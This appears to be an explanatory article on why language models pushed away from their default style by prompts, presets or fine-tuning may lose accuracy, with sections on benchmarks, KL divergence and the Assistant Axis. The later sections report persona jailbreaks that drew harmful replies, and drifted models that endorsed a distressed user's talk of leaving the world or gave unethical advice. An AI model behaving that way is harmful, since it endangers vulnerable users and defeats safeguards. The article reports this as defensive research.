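# Out-of-distribution behaviour in language models whose system prompt or fine-tuning moves them far from their default style

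## How a deployed model gets its default style, and how it is changed

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its coding tool Claude Code that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. A system prompt is standing text that the model receives before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line and other prompt changes together hurt coding quality, with a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line after four days.

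A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies that sell access to one train it to have a default style, which is the tone, length, format and character of its answers when no instruction asks for anything else. This default is easy to change. A shop can have its assistant answer in single sentences, a ChatGPT user can pick a sarcastic version from a menu, and a developer can train a model further until it writes like a solicitor. Such a change may take the model out of distribution, meaning into kinds of text that were rare in or absent from its training, and it may then make more mistakes.

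### Where the default style comes from

Training has two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of books, web pages, computer code and forum threads. The training procedure improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. To predict well, the model must learn more than phrasing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned to multiply.

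Pretraining produces a base model, which has no default style in any useful sense. It continues whatever text it is given in the style of that text, whether a political speech or a forum argument. It can serve as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue and has the model write the assistant's part. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real one. These samples make a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

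Post-training, the second stage, turns this into a lasting habit. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good replies, and training raises the probability of each reply token given everything before it. For a prompt x and reply y, SFT increases log p(y | x), averaged over the examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example replies. The model produces its own, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a score r(x, y), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, so that the average score rises.

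Both methods shape style along with everything else. An example answer that gets the chemistry right also has a length, a tone and an opening phrase, and the model learns those too. Some of the result is deliberate. In its *Anthropic's *Persona selection model*

Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to be conversational, warm and empathetic. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly describes its default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, with room to adapt. Practitioners call the deliberate shaping of this style character training. The RLHF Book's post-training lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* lists removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data as one method. It also describes the subject as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

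Other traits appear without anyone intending them. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which Anthropic called a quirk and also credited with making the model smarter on hard problems. If that is right, part of a model's default style helps it solve hard problems, and removing that part would make it less capable.

Marks and colleagues theorise that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite an experiment in which researchers further trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although this further training included no demonstrations of German replies. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is.

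### What a system prompt is and who writes it

A chat product sends the model much more than the user's last message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. "System" marks text from OpenAI, and "developer" marks text from the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. People commonly use "system prompt" for both. The remaining labels cover the user, the model's earlier replies and the output of tools such as a web browser. Software converts the list into a sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next.

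When messages conflict, OpenAI wants its own system message to take precedence over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's. "Guidelines" rank below all of these and are defaults that operators and users can override, even by implication. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. The model has to learn this order of precedence in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

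OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. The new one drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

Users can add their own text through settings, such as Claude's fields for personal preferences and writing styles or ChatGPT's custom instructions and saved memories. The text ahead of a first question can therefore have three authors, and the user often sees only their own part. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the main prompt for its Claude apps but not the one for Claude Code. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, the model described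 further instructions for memory, web search and other features. Willison concluded that crucial portions remain unpublished, though the evidence is the model's own account of its input.

### Four ways to change the style

The easiest method is to write the style into the system prompt. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* gives operators templates for this. The "efficient" template, which OpenAI recommends for uses such as code generation, rules out opinions, emotional language, emojis, greetings and closing remarks. OpenAI advises operators to start with a minimal personality and test it with evaluations.

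ChatGPT users can change the model's style by choosing a preset personality from a menu. OpenAI offers Default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The company states that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do, but gives no test results with the claim. Its sample replies show why the claim needs testing. The Default and Quirky samples both answer yes to the question of whether ants farm fungi, but only the Default sample explains how the farming works. It names two genera of leafcutter ants and the fungus, and describes how the ants chew leaves into a mulch to grow it on. The Quirky sample mentions mushroom ranches and dinosaurs instead.

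Developers can also change a model's style after release by running more SFT or RL on it. The table gives rough comparisons; actual costs vary widely with the size of the model and the job.

| Method | Cost | Speed | How to undo it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writing time, plus some extra computation per reply | Minutes, before testing | Delete the line | Every reply in one product |
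| Preset personality | None for the user; a prompt, and sometimes training, for the developer | Immediate for the user | Pick another preset | All of one user's chats, including old ones |
| SFT | Example answers and computing time | Hours to weeks | Return to the earlier parameters | Potentially every reply of the new model |
| RL | A scoring method, many sampled replies, computing time | Days to months | Return to the earlier parameters | Potentially every reply, including cases the reward never covered |

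A model gives a reply y the probability p(y | s, x), where s is the system prompt and x is the user's message. Fine-tuning affects behaviour more widely than a new system prompt because it changes p for every s. A new prompt changes only s, so restoring the old prompt restores the old behaviour.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' fondness for metaphors about goblins and gremlins to Nerdy, a retired ChatGPT preset. OpenAI had built Nerdy from a system prompt and an RL reward for playful style, and the reward happened to favour creature words. The company applied the reward only to training samples with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without it. OpenAI suspects that later training spread such habits further by reusing the model's own replies as SFT examples.

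Undoing it was slow. OpenAI retired the preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company relied instead on a line in the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

Claude's prompt appears to contain a similar repair. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because they come off as disingenuous. Willison describes this as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls it a hot fix, and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late. Anthropic does not explain in the prompt why it made the correction there instead of in training. The prompt itself later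 uses "genuinely", in an instruction to acknowledge a user's bad experience of crisis services "proportionately and genuinely".

Corrections of this kind can have side effects. The prompt for the earlier Fable 5 discouraged bullet points in most answers. Breunig complains that the model then packed curt points into dense paragraphs, like a bulleted list without the bullets, and partly blames the rule. This is one reader's judgement, without a controlled comparison, but Anthropic did loosen the rule in 5.1.

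### What counts as a loss of capability

Capability means what a model can get right: in practice, the share of tasks of some kind that it completes correctly under stated conditions. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Four of them recur in work on style:

- MMLU tests knowledge, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- GSM8K tests school mathematics, with word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
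- MT-Bench poses open questions in two turns, and another language model scores the answers.
- IFEval tests instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas.

A score measures a model together with its prompt, so changing the prompt may change the score. When the score drops, people tend to say that the model "got worse", which can mean any of three things.

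The model may be unable to do the task at all. If it used to solve a certain type of equation but, after SFT on chatty replies, failed on every attempt with every prompt, that would be strong evidence that it had lost the ability. A system prompt cannot cause a lasting loss like this because it does not change the model's parameters.

More often the model can still do the task, but less reliably. For example, it might solve 95 of 100 problems by default and 88 when a prompt has it talk like a pirate. Detecting such a drop takes many problems and preferably repeated runs, since one wrong answer is weak evidence.

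A model may also score badly because it did a different task from the one the tester had in mind. The Fable 5.1 prompt calls for a high-level summary whenever someone wants an explanation, unless the person requests depth. A grader who rewards detail will mark that summary down, although the model followed its instructions. Similarly, a model playing a pirate may lose a point for a correct sum because it wrote "forty-two" where the scoring program looks for digits.

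OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* similarly treats misunderstanding a task and making mistakes in carrying it out as separate risks, and deals separately with instructions beyond the model's capabilities. The remedies also differ. A lost ability may need retraining, unreliable work may need more room for reasoning or a milder prompt, and a mismatch of tasks may need only a clearer instruction or a fairer scoring rule. Readers can't tell from a single percentage, such as the 3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code, whether the model reasoned worse or provided less than the test required.

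## What "training distribution" means for a language model

One explanation for a drop like the one in Claude Code is that the new instruction took the model out of distribution. The phrase comes from older and narrower kinds of machine learning, where it has an exact meaning, but that meaning fits language models badly.

### The classical definition

A spam filter is trained on examples that each pair a message x with its correct label y, either spam or legitimate. A message x arrives with probability p(x) and has the label y with probability p(y | x). The product p(x)p(y | x) is the training distribution. If later mail comes from the same distribution, the filter should be about as accurate as it was in testing.

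A distribution shift is a change in either factor. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images, defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label alone. This would happen if the filter were trained on office mail and then used at a school, where the messages would look different but the definition of a scam would be the same. Accuracy can fall because the filter learned only an approximation of p(y | x), which is likely to be poor where there were few training examples.

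A change in p(y | x) itself is usually called concept drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes approving slang. According to the survey, language models perform fairly well under mild covariate shifts because they have trained on so much text, but can fail abruptly under severe ones, such as a move to another language or highly specialised jargon.

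Adding a system prompt can correctly be described as either concept drift or covariate shift, depending on what x includes. Suppose an operator adds the line "answer like a pirate". If x is only the user's message, the right replies change but the inputs do not, which is concept drift. If x is everything the model receives, including the prompt, the inputs change but the rule "follow the instructions" does not, which is covariate shift. In either case, no single y is correct, since thousands of different replies could be good pirate answers.

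*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, widens the definition for language models to include new tools, new goals and changes in how instructions work. It also counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution. This matters for style because the scorer is often another language model. If that model was trained mostly on ordinary assistant replies, pirate talk is unfamiliar to it too, and a low score may be the scorer's error.

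### Three distributions instead of one

The email filter learned from one collection of examples, but a chat model has at least three distributions that a style could be far from.

Pretraining text is the broadest, including court judgments, nursery rhymes and film scripts, with few styles of writing entirely absent. Post-training conversations are far fewer, and they are more alike because most show a helpful assistant. The model's default output is narrower still. Because reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, much of its later training may stay close to how it already writes.

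Pirate talk is common in novels and scripts, probably occasional in post-training data, and very unlike the model's default output. A pirate who correctly explains how to file a tax return is probably rare in all three. Whether a prompt is out of distribution therefore depends on the combination of style and task, and on which distribution is meant.

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares real ChatGPT prompts from different months, groups of users and places. On MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1, random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places 0.05. When the researchers instead measured perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model, the differences were much closer to those between random samples. They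 suspect that pretraining had already covered most of this text, which would explain why prompts far from the fine-tuning data were still unsurprising to the model.

They then fine-tuned small models on one set of prompts and tested them on another. A judge model compared the replies of these mismatched models with those of a model fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts, and preferred the matched model's replies 73% of the time on average. This is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. The share did not rise with the measured distance between prompt sets. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, at 0.61, but the mismatched model lost 87% of comparisons between groups and only 44% of those over time. The figure over time may be lower partly because the two models in that test shared many months of training data.

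An ordinary input can also call for an unusual output. "Explain how vaccines work without using the letter e" is a short English sentence made of common words, but hardly anyone has written a good answer to it.

### KL divergence, with an example

The standard number for how far one probability distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a prompted distribution P and a default distribution Q over the possible next words w, it is

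KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the prompt to its probability without the prompt, weighted by the first of these probabilities. The total is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a user asks whether whales are fish, only three first words are possible, and a system prompt asks for a casual tone.

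| First word | Default | Prompted | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7) = −0.251 |
| Whales | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.122 |
| Nope | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.805 |

The sum is about 0.68 nats. Since e to the power 0.68 is roughly 2, a word the prompted model chooses is, on geometric average, about twice as likely with the prompt as without it. The divergence in the opposite direction, of the default from the prompted distribution, is 0.63 nats. The values for individual words add up over a reply, so longer replies tend to have larger totals.

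All three words can begin a correct answer, so the casual prompt may have done no harm. Suppose the same probabilities applied instead to three answers to 7 × 8: "56", "54" and "58". The divergence would again be 0.68 nats, but accuracy would fall from 70% to 20%. If the third answer had been the correct one, accuracy would have risen from 10% to 50%. Even a tiny divergence can be harmful. If "56" falls from 51% to 49% while "54" rises from 49% to 51%, the divergence is less than 0.001 nats, but a model set to output the most likely word now gets the answer wrong.

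KL divergence therefore measures how much a model's output has changed, not how good it is, although researchers have also used it to predict how much a model forgets in further training. In this example, it measures distance only from the default output, and a style far from the default may still be common in the pretraining text.

### Evidence that rarity lowers accuracy

To test whether rarity itself matters, researchers need tasks that are equally hard but differ in how common they are. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same method decodes all 25 shifts, but people mostly write about three of them. A shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

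The researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred encoded news sentences at each shift, told it the shift and showed it one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1 and 76% at shift 3, but only 2% at shift 2. It decoded at least half at shift 13 and less than 3% at every other shift. Difficulty can't explain these differences, since counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three. The mistakes were often fluent. At shift 8, GPT-4 turned a sentence about there being another reason into "Say what you, think and then be silent."

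A sorting test supports the same reading. GPT-4 put words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. The researchers estimate that the first task is about 150 times as common as the second in C4, a public collection of web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, the scores were 82% and 80%, so the gap with words evidently doesn't come from difficulty in reversing an order.

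The result most relevant to style is that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct output was unlikely text. It reversed a sequence of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Rare inputs usually mattered less. McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, by which P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If the model had learned the task perfectly, the first factor would leave only one possible answer. Because it has learned the task imperfectly, several answers remain possible, and the second factor raises the probability of the one that is more common as text. By this argument, a system prompt in plain English may still cause errors if it calls for unusual replies. However, the unlikely sentences in the experiment were scrambled nonsense, which is much stranger than fluent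 text in the voice of a pirate.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before they answer, show much less of this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. For o1 the figures were 100% and 99.9%, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with the letter i. On ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely.

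Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) report in *Strategy-Induct* that a later model, o3-mini, did better still, decoding 98% of words across all 25 shifts when set to high reasoning effort. The test used single seven-letter words from the most probable group, so it shows that rare shifts were no longer an obstacle, but not how the model handles rare outputs.

More recent models still fail on some rare material. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave models 80 programming problems to solve in Python and in five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made awkward on purpose. In one of them, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. The best models, including GPT-5.4, solved every problem in Python but at most 11% in any esoteric language, even with the documentation in the prompt and several attempts. The awkward syntax is an obvious alternative explanation for the low scores,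 which do not simply follow rarity. Models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 public code repositories, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028.

Coding agents seem to have found a way round the obstacle. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six agents that could run code and found that they adapted by writing programs that write programs. Similarly, when Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o for a Python function along with each cipher answer in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, every function worked, even when the answer was wrong. A similar approach might work for style, with the model solving a problem in its usual manner and then rewriting the result.

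A model can answer from familiar training text even when the prompt contains the right answer. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about tables with altered facts. The models could often read a single altered cell correctly, but their accuracy fell on questions that needed several steps, and in many cases they began to use real-world facts instead of the table in their explanations.

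Unlike these studies, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) controlled what their models trained on in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on public text mixed with invented tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simplified version that the researchers could analyse exactly, a model with room for N features keeps the N with the largest product of task frequency and feature strength. A small model learns something from each rare example, but training on common tasks overwrites it before the next rare example arrives. This is the best evidence that rarity causes failure, but it concerns rare tasks in small models, and a rare style may behave differently.

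### When users write in unusual styles

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing style in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They had a language model rewrite the questions of three benchmarks as 1,200 invented people might have asked them. Each person combined one of 100 base characters with an attribute such as age, native language or schooling. They discarded any rewrite that no longer led to the right answer. Ten models with publicly available parameters then answered the questions, which covered conversations, common sense and data-science code.

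The wording affected accuracy. Qwen-3-32B got 78% of the common-sense questions right in the best-scoring quarter of writing styles and 73% in the worst. For code, the figures were 18% and 12%. Fourteen of the invented people ranked in the bottom quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models, and nine of them were described as "less than high school-educated". The low-scoring rewrites had simpler sentences and more hedging than the high-scoring ones, which were more academic and technical.

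Truong and colleagues suspect that training favours formal, standard writing. They did not measure how common each style was in the training data, and simple, hedged prose is not rare on the web. Some questions may have scored low because they were less clear. The pattern also varied by task. Different models tended to do badly for the same people on the conversation questions (a correlation of 0.84), but barely did so on common sense (0.07). The experiment changed the user's writing style, not the model's, so it provides only indirect evidence about system prompts.

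### Five explanations for a loss

A change of style might make a model less accurate for at least five reasons, of which rarity is only one. Each leads to a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

The phrase "out of distribution" suggests that the loss occurs because the model has had too little training in producing such text. If so, the loss should grow with the rarity of the style. Newspaper prose is unlike a chatbot's default style but abundant in pretraining data, so it should cause little loss, while an invented dialect should cause much more. If the two cause the same loss at equal length, the explanation is wrong.

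Instructions may also compete with the task, because a reply has to satisfy all of them at once and the word that suits the style may not be the one the calculation needs. If so, the number and strictness of the rules should matter more than their strangeness, so ten ordinary formatting rules should reduce accuracy more than one loose request to sound like a wizard. If the ten rules were harmless, competition would be a poor explanation. The cipher results of Chen and colleagues provide slight evidence of competition. When they told o3-mini to identify a strategy before solving the problem, its score at high effort fell from 98% to 25%. They attributed the drop to wrongly formatted answers, so the model may have decoded the words correctly and failed only to present them as the scoring program required.

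A third possible explanation is that models learn to predict other people's mistakes during pretraining. The next line of a struggling pupil's homework is often wrong, so a model that continues the homework accurately will write a wrong line. A persona prompt could have a similar effect by making the model imitate an author who knows less than the model does. This could also explain the low scores of the nine personas with little schooling, if the models were matching their replies to the user's apparent level. If this explanation is right, the drop in performance depends on the competence of the imitated author. A model playing a child should do worse at algebra than one playing a professor who speaks in verse, even if the two styles are equally unusual. A model playing a medieval physician should be wrong about infection but still able to count. The explanation would be refuted if performance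 dropped equally for the child and the professor.

Short styles raise a separate problem. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a one-sentence limit leaves too few tokens for a long calculation. Musawi and Lu found that when GPT-4o could answer ciphers in any format, it got 82% right at shift 3, 40% at shift 6 and 34% at shift 9. When told to output only the answer, it got 64%, 11% and 4%. When asked to write a table of letter substitutions before the answer, it produced correct tables, but it beat its answer-only score only at shift 3, with 80%. It got 10% and 2% at the other two shifts. If having too few tokens causes the loss, simple recall should be unaffected, and the loss should disappear when the model can reason in an unlimited hidden draft before giving its short reply.

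Finally, the aims of a style may conflict with accuracy. An assistant told to be agreeable is more likely to endorse a customer's mistaken sum, and it may be following its instructions perfectly when it does. If this conflict explains its errors, the instruction should make it less accurate when the user proposes a wrong answer but not when the user proposes nothing. If accuracy falls equally in both cases, the explanation is wrong.

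A single prompt can change several things at once. A prompt that asks the model to answer in two lines as a cheerful six-year-old limits length, adds rules and implies an author who can't do algebra, so a drop in the model's score would not show which of these caused it.

### Why outsiders can seldom prove that a prompt is out of distribution

Showing that a kind of text is rare in the training data requires searching that data, but the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish theirs. Sharma and Chopra accept that claims about these models must rest on public stand-ins, so they counted code repositories. Stand-ins can mislead, as the public dataset C4 shows. Shift 13 is by far the most common shift cipher in C4, but GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents.

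Post-training data are even harder to guess. OpenAI had trained models on its Nerdy prompt, so the prompt was part of their training distribution, though an outsider might well have called it unusual. Any developer that sells preset personalities has a reason to do the same, so a persona that was outside the training distribution of a 2023 model may be within that of a 2026 model.

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) divide a shift into parts that researchers can observe and parts that they cannot, and point out that established corrections deal only with the observable parts. They assume a strength for the unobservable parts and calculate a bound on how bad performance could get, but this does not identify what was missing from training.

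Researchers can be sure that an input is outside a model's training distribution only when they control the training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then put typos into its input. The typos were therefore almost certainly new to the model. Nobody can do this with a finished commercial model, and results from a small model may not apply to it.

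Without such control, researchers can easily argue in a circle by concluding that a prompt was out of distribution because the model failed on it. To avoid this, they need a measure of distance that does not depend on the model's score. One such measure is KL divergence, which is computed from the model's outputs. Another uses the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks how close the model is to its default character.

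## Measuring distance from the default inside the model

A language model computes each token in a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes an altered list to the next. Anyone who has a model's parameters can record these lists while it answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used such recordings to measure how far a model is from its default character. The team studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All three are older and less capable than the leading commercial models. None used long reasoning before answering, and the team switched off Qwen's thinking mode.

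### From 275 roles to one direction

The team drew up a list of 275 roles, including editor, lawyer, pirate and ghost. Claude Sonnet 4 helped with the list and wrote five system prompts for each role. The team also prepared 240 questions whose answers should depend on character, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. For comparison, each model also gave 1,200 replies to the same questions without an assigned role, with a neutral system prompt or none.

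A judge model then sorted the role replies into those that played the role fully, those that played it while still identifying as an AI, and those that did not play it at all. The researchers discarded the last group and, for each role, averaged the activations of each remaining group at a middle layer, over every token of every reply. Averaging removes most of what belongs to a particular question or sentence and leaves a vector, or list of numbers, for the role. Some roles yielded two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

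Principal component analysis summarises how such vectors differ. It treats each vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and finds the straight line along which the points are most spread out, which is the first component. The second component is the line of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A few components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, with four needed in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

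In all three models, the first component had evaluators, analysts and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that spans all the roles, the default character was 0.03 from the evaluators' end. On each of the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end.

This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

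axis = average default vector − average of the fully played role vectors

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction, with higher values nearer the default. The axis points in much the same direction as the first component, but the researchers recommend computing it by subtraction because the first component may capture something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

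Suppose a model had only two activations and three roles:

| Replies | First number | Second number | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Analyst | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pirate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poet | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The three roles average (2, 2). Subtracting this average from the default gives (3, 0), so the axis runs along the first number, and a reply's position on it is that number. Along this axis, the pirate and the poet are equally far from the default, although they differ in the second number, which the axis does not measure.

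The axis leaves out much more in real models, where all the role components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects content and syntax. When the team repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, "concise" lay near one end of Gemma's second component, which is at right angles to the one that tracked likeness to the Assistant. A word limit like the one in Claude Code might therefore change replies a great deal without moving the model far along the axis. A cynical preset would probably move it further, since "sarcastic" and "flippant" were among the traits least like Llama's default.

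As with KL divergence, a style far from the default on this measure may still be common in pretraining text. The researchers found nearly the same components when they ran the role replies through Gemma's base model, so the contrast between consultants and bards evidently comes from pretraining.

Distance inside the model seems to correlate with distance in the output. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares the two for 22 personas. It measures output distance with a log-likelihood ratio, which is closely related to KL divergence. It measures internal distance as the full distance between a persona's average activations and the Assistant's, not as the position on Lu and colleagues' axis. The correlation between the two measures was 0.73.

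### Pushing a model along the axis

A direction can be useful for measuring a change of character without causing it. Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis has an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the axis to the activations at every token. They prompted the models with 50 roles close to the default, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?"

Without steering, the models typically played the assigned role while still identifying as AIs. When the researchers steered them away from the Assistant, all three adopted another identity more often. Qwen, playing an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma usually gave itself a nonhuman name, and Llama took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever the role. Gemma, playing a judge, wrote, for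 example, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft".

Steering also affected safety. The team used jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that told the model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. These drew harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate significantly, and the model often gave a harmless answer instead of refusing. Steering away raised the rate slightly, until at high strengths output quality fell. That fall is a sign of lost capability, but it came from altering the activations directly, and the team did not measure it as accuracy on a benchmark.

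### Drift in long conversations

A model can also leave its default character without being told to. Researchers call this persona drift, and they use the same term when a prompted personality fades. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024 Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Lu and colleagues attribute that result to the model giving less weight to its system prompt as the conversation grew.

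They looked for drift from the default by having a stronger model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, and repeated this with three different models as the user. Coding conversations stayed near the default end of the axis. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably when users asked for particular creative voices. In all three models being tested, conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI moved far towards the other end. In one, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea.

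The drift was less steady than the word suggests. A user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Ordinary requests could also return a model to its default range. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and gave unethical advice until a series of how-to questions brought it back to that range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts.

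Replies further from the default were more often followed by harmful ones, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, but the role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance alone would be a poor guide to how a character will behave, and there is no obvious reason it would be a better guide to the character's ability at tasks such as algebra.

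Coding may also be less stable than these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models excerpts from a real Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns, then asked personal questions such as which programming language they liked best. A model would typically deny having preferences after filler text of the same length, but might choose Python after the real session. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner, and the real session lowered the score by at least 0.3 for 17 of the models. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score dropped by 1.2 points and GPT-6's barely changed.

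These figures depend on the judge model. When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed about whether the average score had gone down or up. The shift in manner also did not clearly make the models worse programmers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no consistent effect on four new programming tasks, but the test could easily have missed a loss of accuracy because each task had only three attempts and the results mainly described speed.

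### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant might prevent drift, but Anthropic, where several of Lu's co-authors work, warns that it could also damage capabilities. The team therefore designed activation capping, which acts only when a model goes too far from its default. If h is the list of activations, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest position allowed, the rule is

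h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position on the axis. If it is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. In the two-number example, with τ at 4, the pirate's (1, 1) becomes (4, 1), while the analyst and the default do not change. The pirate keeps its second number, so capping removes only the part of the character that lies along the axis.

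The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded, which was close to the default's average. They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the later part of the network. They then repeated the jailbreaks and ran four benchmarks: IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence.

*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some of the scores. Harmful replies fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Both rates fell by about half, which matches Anthropic's summary, although Lu and colleagues give the figure as "nearly 60%" in the paper. Benchmark scores held steady or rose a little. Qwen went from 81% to 83% on GSM8K, and Llama from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench. These gains could be due to chance, since the tests used only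 1,000 GSM8K problems and 171 EQ-Bench problems.

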